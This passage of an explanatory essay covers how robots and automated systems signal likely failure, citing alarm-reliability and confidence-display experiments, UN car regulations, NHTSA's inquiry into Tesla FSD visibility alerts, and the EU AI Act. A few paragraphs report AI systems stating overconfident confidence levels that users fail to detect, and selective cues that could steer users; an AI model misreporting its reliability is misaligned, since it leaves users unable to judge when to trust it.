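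Checking reduced how much people got done in their other task. When at most half the alarms were correct, people who could check completed 19 per cent fewer orders than people in the first experiment. They also checked more than they needed to. An alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being correct leaves as much doubt as one with a 90 per cent chance, and the penalties for a wrong decision were equal, but people checked the 10 per cent alarms far more often. They seemed to mind missing a fault more than doing an unnecessary repair.

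A robot could make its warnings easier to check by sending its owner a picture of the object it is about to lift. This would work well if the robot warned that it might have chosen the wrong object, but less well for a wet glass, since the owner can't tell from a picture whether it will slip.

Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when people can't check the alarms and more than half of them are correct, since people would act on nearly every alarm anyway. A robot that predicts it will drop a glass could leave the glass on the table.

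### Warnings in several grades

A system with one kind of warning gives the same signal for a 6 per cent risk as for a 60 per cent risk. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed likelihood alarms, which have two or more levels. Suppose the robot in the first example could divide its 108 warnings into 18 red ones, six of them correct, and 90 yellow ones, three of them correct. A red warning would mean a 33 per cent chance of a drop and a yellow one about 3 per cent. If dealing with a drop takes twenty minutes, the owner would do best to carry only the red-flagged objects, losing 98 minutes instead of the 128 lost by carrying every flagged object. If it takes six minutes, the owner would have good reason to ignore single-level warnings, but carrying the red-flagged objects would reduce the loss from 60 minutes to 42.

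Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two kinds of alarm in the simulated plant. People acted on about 70 per cent of the plain alarms, which were correct 43 per cent of the time. With the graded version, they acted on 99 per cent of the red alarms, which were correct 88 per cent of the time, and on 31 per cent of the yellow warnings, which were correct 29 per cent of the time. People trusted the graded system more and did better at both their tasks, and they did best when they could also check the alarms.

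In a second experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a system with an amber level between red and yellow. The 44 participants could not check the containers. All three systems flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers, and about 29 of those 68 were faulty. The last two columns are estimates from the published averages, assuming that people chose at random among alerts of the same colour.

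| System | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers caught | Unnecessary repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

Grading the alerts led to significantly fewer wrong decisions, but only because people did fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faults. People with red and yellow alerts caught nearly every fault marked red but missed most of those marked yellow, so grading had moved the cry-wolf effect to the yellow alerts.

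People using the three-colour system treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a plain alarm with a higher threshold might work as well. An alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases would have sounded 34 times and been correct about 68 per cent of the time. If people acted on every alarm, as most did in Manzey's experiments when 70 per cent of alarms were correct, they would catch about 23 faults, more than with any of the systems in the table.

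*Do we really need more stages?*, a later comparison, supports this idea. A plain alarm with a stricter threshold improved people's ability to tell faulty containers from good ones, as the four-stage system did. People using it also missed the fewest faults of any system, although the alarm itself missed more. A maker could reasonably try raising the threshold before adding more colours. Grades are more useful when owners differ in how much a drop matters to them, because no single threshold would suit them all.

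### How well people use a confidence number

A robot could report a number instead of showing two or three colours, which in principle gives its user more information. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested how much of that information people use. Participants looked at pictures of blue and orange dots and said which colour was more common. In some trials, a computer aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its answer first. In two of the three experiments, it added a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".

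The researchers measured how well people could tell the two kinds of picture apart with a standard score, d′ ("d-prime"). They treated orange pictures as the ones to detect:

d′ = z(share of orange pictures called orange) − z(share of blue pictures called orange)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. People working alone scored about 2.0, and the aid scored 3.0. If a person and an aid make independent errors and combine their evidence in the best possible way, their joint score is:

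d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²) = √(2.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.6

| Who decides | Approximate d′ | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 2.5 | 90% |
| Aid alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best possible combination | 3.6 | 96% |

The aid helped, but people would have done better by copying its answer every time. Seeing the number made no measurable difference. People's d′ improved by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments that showed the number, and by 0.55 in the one that showed only the colour.

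One objection is that the number was hard to interpret. If both colours were equally common, a strength of 2.14 meant the aid was 99.8 per cent likely to be right, while 0.3 meant only 71 per cent. Participants knew only that higher was better, and had to learn the rest from feedback. Bartlett and McCarley later varied how the aid presented its judgements in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, but this did not change how much people depended on it.

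*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two faces matched. People helped by a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when it could have helped them most.

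These results seem to conflict with the chemical-plant experiments, in which people responded sensibly to colours. The difference may be that the plant operators knew how often each colour was correct and had nothing else to go on, while people looking at dots or faces also had their own impression and gave it too much weight. A robot's owner often has their own impression too. If a glass looks dry and easy to hold, the owner may dismiss a warning based on a slip that only the gripper has detected. A message that gives the reason, such as "this glass is slipping", might be harder to dismiss than a number, but these experiments did not test that.

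### Confident failures

In the example with 1,000 objects, a lack of warning nearly always meant that the robot would not drop the object, because the detector caught nine drops in ten. It may catch far fewer in situations its training did not cover. On new tasks with a real robot, for example, early warnings from Podolinsky and colleagues' detector were hardly better than random.

Suppose the owner buys crystal glasses unlike anything in the robot's training data. The robot drops 30 of the first 100. It warns before three of those drops and gives seven false alarms. It is silent for the other 90 glasses and drops 27 of them, or 30 per cent. The owner has learned from long experience that a silent robot has about a 0.1 per cent chance of dropping a glass, so the real risk is some 270 times as high as the owner expects. Users are less prepared for a signal to fail in a new situation the better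 it has worked in familiar ones. An owner whose robot had never given warnings might have stayed closer to the new glasses.

The robot may also report a confidence level that is too high. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared people who used a well-calibrated AI system with people whose system reported too much or too little confidence. Only 26 per cent of people with the overconfident system recognised the problem, as did 29 per cent of those with the underconfident one. Most thought the reported confidence was about right.

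Participants adopted 70 per cent of the overconfident system's suggestions, compared with 57 per cent of the well-calibrated system's. The rate of over-reliance was also higher with the overconfident system, at 41 per cent compared with 28 per cent, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system or its confidence.

This is hardly the users' fault. Suppose a robot reports 90 per cent confidence for a group of tasks but succeeds at only 75 per cent of them. A user who recorded every result would need about 40 of those tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The robot's maker can run that test much more easily than its owner can.

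Testing before sale won't cover every glass an owner might buy, so the robot also needs a way to show when its estimate is unreliable. Saying "I haven't handled this kind of glass before" would be more honest than giving a number or staying silent. A measure of how much the current situation differs from past ones could trigger this message.

### Signalling only when the user is likely to misjudge

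Frequent signals take effort to follow, as Kunze and colleagues found with the heartbeat display, and people may stop noticing them. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada (2020), a reliability indicator that was always visible did not stop people from over-relying on a system, but an additional signal did. Okamura and Yamada's method gives that signal when a person's recent choices show too much or too little reliance.

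Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, try to act before the mistake. Their software works as follows:

1. It estimates the probability p that the AI system will succeed at the next task.
2. It predicts the probability r that the person will leave the task to the system, first with the system's confidence on display and then without it.
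3. It calculates the gap |r − p| for each case.
4. It shows the confidence only if doing so would narrow the gap by more than a set amount. (The printed rule has the inequality the wrong way round, judging by the explanation next to it.)

In one case, the system had an 85 per cent chance of success. The software predicted a 66 per cent chance that the person would use the system if they saw its confidence, and a 35 per cent chance if they didn't. Showing the confidence would narrow the gap between the system's chance of success and the person's chance of using it from 50 percentage points to about 20, so the software showed it. The person used the system, and it succeeded.

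For each of 60 images of distorted letters, participants chose whether to read the letters themselves or leave them to the system. The researchers trained the prediction software on the choices of 151 people and tested it on 52 others. When the software showed confidence at random moments, people chose less well the less often they saw it, but showing it less often made little difference to their choices when the software selected the moments.

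The failures in this task followed a pattern, which probably helped people do without the signal. The system read some styles of image much better than others, and 21 of the 45 people who left comments had used features such as a blue background to decide. Like the owner who knows about wet glass, they needed few warnings. An owner would find it harder to do without the signal if the robot's failures followed no visible pattern.

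Selective signals can also fail badly. One participant, who was shown no confidence figure, left the first three images to the system, and it got all three wrong. The participant then stopped using it and missed a success on the fifth image. Just before the fifth image, the software had estimated a 96 per cent chance that this person would use the system, although they had seen it fail three times and had already given up on it once.

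Silence is also harder to interpret when the robot signals selectively. It could mean that the robot expects to succeed, or that it expects to fail but predicts the owner will carry the glass anyway. If that prediction is wrong, the owner gets no warning and hands over the glass. People already see warnings in gestures that predict nothing, and could just as easily take this silence for reassurance.

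The time saved has to justify that risk. Suppose a robot gives 108 spoken warnings of three seconds each, and leaving out 80 of them, for objects its owner already carries, would save four minutes. If a drop takes twenty minutes to deal with, following a warning saves the owner about 40 seconds on average, so six wrongly omitted warnings would cancel the saving. To save time overall, the robot would have to predict its owner's choices correctly for more than 92 per cent of those 80 objects. Fukuchi and Yamada's software predicted about 82 per cent of people's choices correctly.

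A further objection is that such a system steers people by selecting information for its effect on their choices, and they don't know what it has left out. Fukuchi and Yamada displayed the system's raw confidence instead of its estimated probability of success because raw confidence had led to better choices in a pilot test. Such steering is defensible when the aim is to help the user, but a maker could use the same method to keep people using a robot they would rather switch off.

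The target is also questionable. The gap is zero when a person uses the system as often as it succeeds, which is the same mistake people made when they acted on some alarms and ignored others. If a robot has a 90 per cent chance of carrying a glass safely and a drop takes twenty minutes to deal with, a careful owner should carry the glass themselves every time, rather than one time in ten. The method would count this as under-reliance and might lead the owner to hand the glass to the robot more often. This probably mattered little in the experiment, where most estimates were close to 0 or 100 per cent, but a kitchen robot would face many cases in between.

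Selective signalling is easier to defend for small risks. A robot could skip warnings about plastic cups that its owner always carries, but warn about every object whose expected damage exceeds a limit the owner has set. Silence would then always mean at least that the robot's estimate of the damage is within that limit.

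## What robots in use tell people about their limits, and what rules and guidelines ask

Few products on the market give users an estimate of how likely a particular task is to fail. Makers usually list known limits in a manual and program the system to give an alert when it detects that it has reached one. How much this helps depends on which limits the system can detect, how early it detects them, and who receives the alert.

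### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers conditionally automated cars that keep to a motorway lane. The car must detect when it has to hand back control, and its request for the driver to take over must become more insistent if the driver does not respond. Unless there is a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to bring itself to a stop. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which Germany approved under this regulation in December 2021, worked this way.

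A takeover request is either on or off, so it gives a driver who is answering emails no advance sign that the fog is thickening and a request has become more likely. The heartbeat display gave simulator drivers that information, and they kept larger safety margins when they had to take over.

Ten seconds' notice is also hard to provide. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 313 metres in that time. If fog limits its sensors to 90 metres, a car that reacts only when it detects a stopped lorry gives the driver less than three seconds. To give ten seconds, it has to react to the fog itself, before it detects an obstacle. The regulation therefore also requires makers to ensure that the car detects conditions that shorten its sensors' range and responds to them, for example by slowing down or handing back control.

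UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance, or partial automation. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, warn a driver who isn't, and tell the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. Makers must also explain those limits and avoid misleading customers about what the system can do.

The attention warnings depend on what the driver is doing, not on how likely the car is to fail. A car can comply with that part of the regulation while giving the same warning whether the driver looks away on a clear road or in blinding sun.

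### Cameras that could not see

Neither regulation applies in the United States, where makers certify their own cars and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards. One of its investigations concerns warnings that came late or not at all. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which poor visibility impaired those cameras.

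Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and, at the same time, added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had moved to a more serious stage of investigation that covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

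FSD may have missed the vehicle and failed to give a warning for the same reason. It uses its cameras to drive, and the warning software relies on the same camera system to judge whether the view is clear. Glare that hides a car can also keep the software from detecting that the view is obstructed, much as clear glass can fool a depth camera. Adding a second kind of sensor, such as radar, which glare does not blind, would make this less likely.

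Tesla began to develop an improved version of the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If it does, it would be better than any warning, because the driver would not have to do anything. But Tesla's statement was only about glare, so drivers would still need warnings about fog and dust.

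Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because a warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. The agency's files therefore contain mostly failures, and they may be missing some of those because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying crashes consistently.

### The alert that lost its chime

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had stopped the system from working properly, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

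In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, the agency asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to act.

Removing the chime probably matters more than changing the colour. A driver looking out of the side window can hear a chime but would miss a silent yellow message on the screen. The colour may also affect drivers less than it did people in the chemical-plant experiments, who knew that yellow alerts were usually wrong.

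NHTSA's letter does not give Tesla's reasons for the quieter alert, so it is not evidence that false alarms or distraction led to the change. Tesla may still have had a good reason. If most of the alerts were false, a quieter one would annoy drivers less and might keep them from ignoring it altogether. NHTSA separately asks about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases.

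The letter is also a good list of what anyone would need to know to judge a warning system. For two versions of the software, the agency requests four counts:

- poor visibility that the software detected
- poor visibility that it missed
- good visibility that it mistook for poor
- good visibility that it recognised as good

The first two give the share of real cases that the software catches. The first and third give the share of its detections that are right.

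These counts would not show whether a warning came in time. An alert half a second before impact would count as a success, and some scores for robot failure detectors have the same weakness. NHTSA therefore also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. It also asks what confidence level triggers each alert and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. In those conditions, the driver cannot conclude anything from the absence of an alert.

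For each crash, Tesla must also count the alerts about poor visibility by type, including a type called "Non-Driver Facing". The count for that type would show whether a car had detected poor visibility without telling the driver, who was supposed to respond to it.

Drivers also form expectations from what a company says in public. The letter lists 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, a post said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, the company wrote that the system can drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla's website does state, in smaller print at the bottom of the page, that drivers must actively supervise the car. Both the posts and the absence of an alert in low sun may wrongly lead a driver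 to believe that the car can see.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply to NHTSA's requests, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about alert thresholds and false detections. NHTSA was then still gathering evidence and had not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. If it did, a missing warning would count as a fault in the car, even though the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

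In an earlier investigation of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Tesla responded to the investigation with a recall in December 2023 that added controls and alerts to keep drivers attentive. These can make a driver look up more often, but they don't show when the car is most likely to need help.

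### Robots that call someone else

A robotaxi can't count on its passenger to take over, because the passenger may be in the back seat and unable to drive. Waymo's cars instead contact a remote worker when they need help interpreting a situation. The worker answers questions or suggests a route while the car keeps control of the driving, according to a 2024 company post. Starship's pavement delivery robots can also contact remote staff. These requests work much like KnowNo's questions about the two bowls, except that an employee answers them.

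The passenger's screen in a Waymo car shows nearby road users and the planned route. This makes the car's movements easier to predict, but it doesn't show how likely the car is to get stuck. Leaving that out is reasonable because passengers can do little about it, although someone who has to catch a train might want to know.

Owners of home robots can often do a chore themselves, so they benefit from knowing which chores the robot cannot do. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Owners then know that the robot cannot do a whole type of chore on its own, but they get no estimate of how likely it is to succeed with each object it picks up.

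Remote help can also distort the owner's estimate of the robot. Suppose a robot would fail at one task in ten, but a remote worker steps in each time without the owner knowing. The owner sees a perfect record, which accurately describes the service and can be relied on while the service lasts. But if the internet connection fails or the company cuts its staff, the robot will start to fail and the owner won't expect it. The maker could prevent this misjudgment by reporting how often someone had to help.

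Factories have often kept humanoids away from people. Agility Robotics' Digit, for example, has moved containers in areas that people stay out of. This separation protects workers whether or not the robot can foresee its failures, and leaves technicians to deal with stoppages, but it isn't practical in a kitchen that people share with the robot.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to come with instructions that state the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output.

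As of December 2026, these articles do not apply to any robot. According to the law firm Cooley, they were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

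Under the same regulation, Articles 13 and 14 of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, the category that includes most robots. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect these articles to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act already treated cars similarly, leaving their detailed requirements to vehicle-approval law.

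Medical devices remain under the Act itself, so a surgical robot in the high-risk class would have to meet both articles from August 2028, with two exceptions. The Commission may limit the requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and a model lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on sale as long as its design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot of such a model in 2029 without the information that Article 13 requires.

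Many household robots may fall outside the high-risk class. For AI built into a larger product, much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union has clarified that AI intended only for convenience, automation or user assistance does not perform a safety function. Software that stops an arm from hitting a child clearly performs one, but software that estimates whether the arm will drop a plate might not. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so the maker of a robot that carries pans of boiling water would find it harder to argue that grasping is only a convenience.

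### Voluntary guidance

IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The lowest level for users calls for documentation of how the system works. At higher levels, a user can ask a robot why it has just done something, or what it would do in a given situation. The user could then learn that the robot would lift a wet glass by its stem, but not how likely it is to drop the glass.

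Kraus, Babel and colleagues (2022) give designers 60 topics to work through in their Trustworthy and Acceptable Human-Robot Interaction (TA-HRI) checklist. They aim for appropriate trust as well as acceptance, but present the checklist as a basis for discussion, so it sets no minimum that a robot could fail to meet. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), which advises on robots in workplaces, likewise treats both too much and too little trust as risks. It emphasises consultation with workers and training, which is most useful when someone knows which situations to teach.

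### Averages, known limits and single attempts

The rules call for several kinds of information, some of which would be more useful than others to the owner of the kitchen robot whose failures follow no visible pattern.

| Information | Where it is required | Value to that owner |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | Article 13 | Helps decide whether to buy the robot, but not which objects to carry |
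| Known limits | Articles 13 and 14, Regulation 171 | None, because nobody has found a pattern |
| An alert when the system detects a limit | Regulations 157 and 171 | Useful if the robot detects the problem before it lifts the object |
| A probability of failure for each attempt | None of these rules | Potentially the most useful, if the estimates discriminate well |

If the wording of Article 13 applied to both kitchen robots, one maker would have to disclose its robot's 90 per cent success rate and its trouble with wet glass, which is nearly everything its customers need to know. The other maker could comply in full by disclosing the same 90 per cent and stating truthfully that it knows of no circumstances that affect it. That robot would still break plates, and its customers could not predict when.

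The experiments best support explaining the robot's known limits, at least where users can recognise when those limits apply. Such an explanation helped operators in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, and it needs no display that competes for attention. A general reminder about over-reliance seems less likely to help much, and it may lower reliance even on tasks the robot does well. The experiment with icing advice suggests that average figures also have limited value during use.

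A law requiring every robot to report its chance of failing before every attempt would be premature. Early-warning detectors are still unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, and users often fail to notice when a system is overconfident. Many of the reported numbers would not deserve attention, and some would lead people to trust a robot with the wrong task.

Lawmakers could more realistically require makers to disclose how well their robots' warnings work. A maker would have to state what share of failures its robot warns of, what share of the warnings are false, and how many seconds' notice they give. It would also have to list the conditions in which the robot can't detect that something is wrong. Buyers could then judge whether the warnings are worth following, and makers would have a reason to improve them. NHTSA requested almost all of this information in its letter to Tesla, but only after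 nine crashes.
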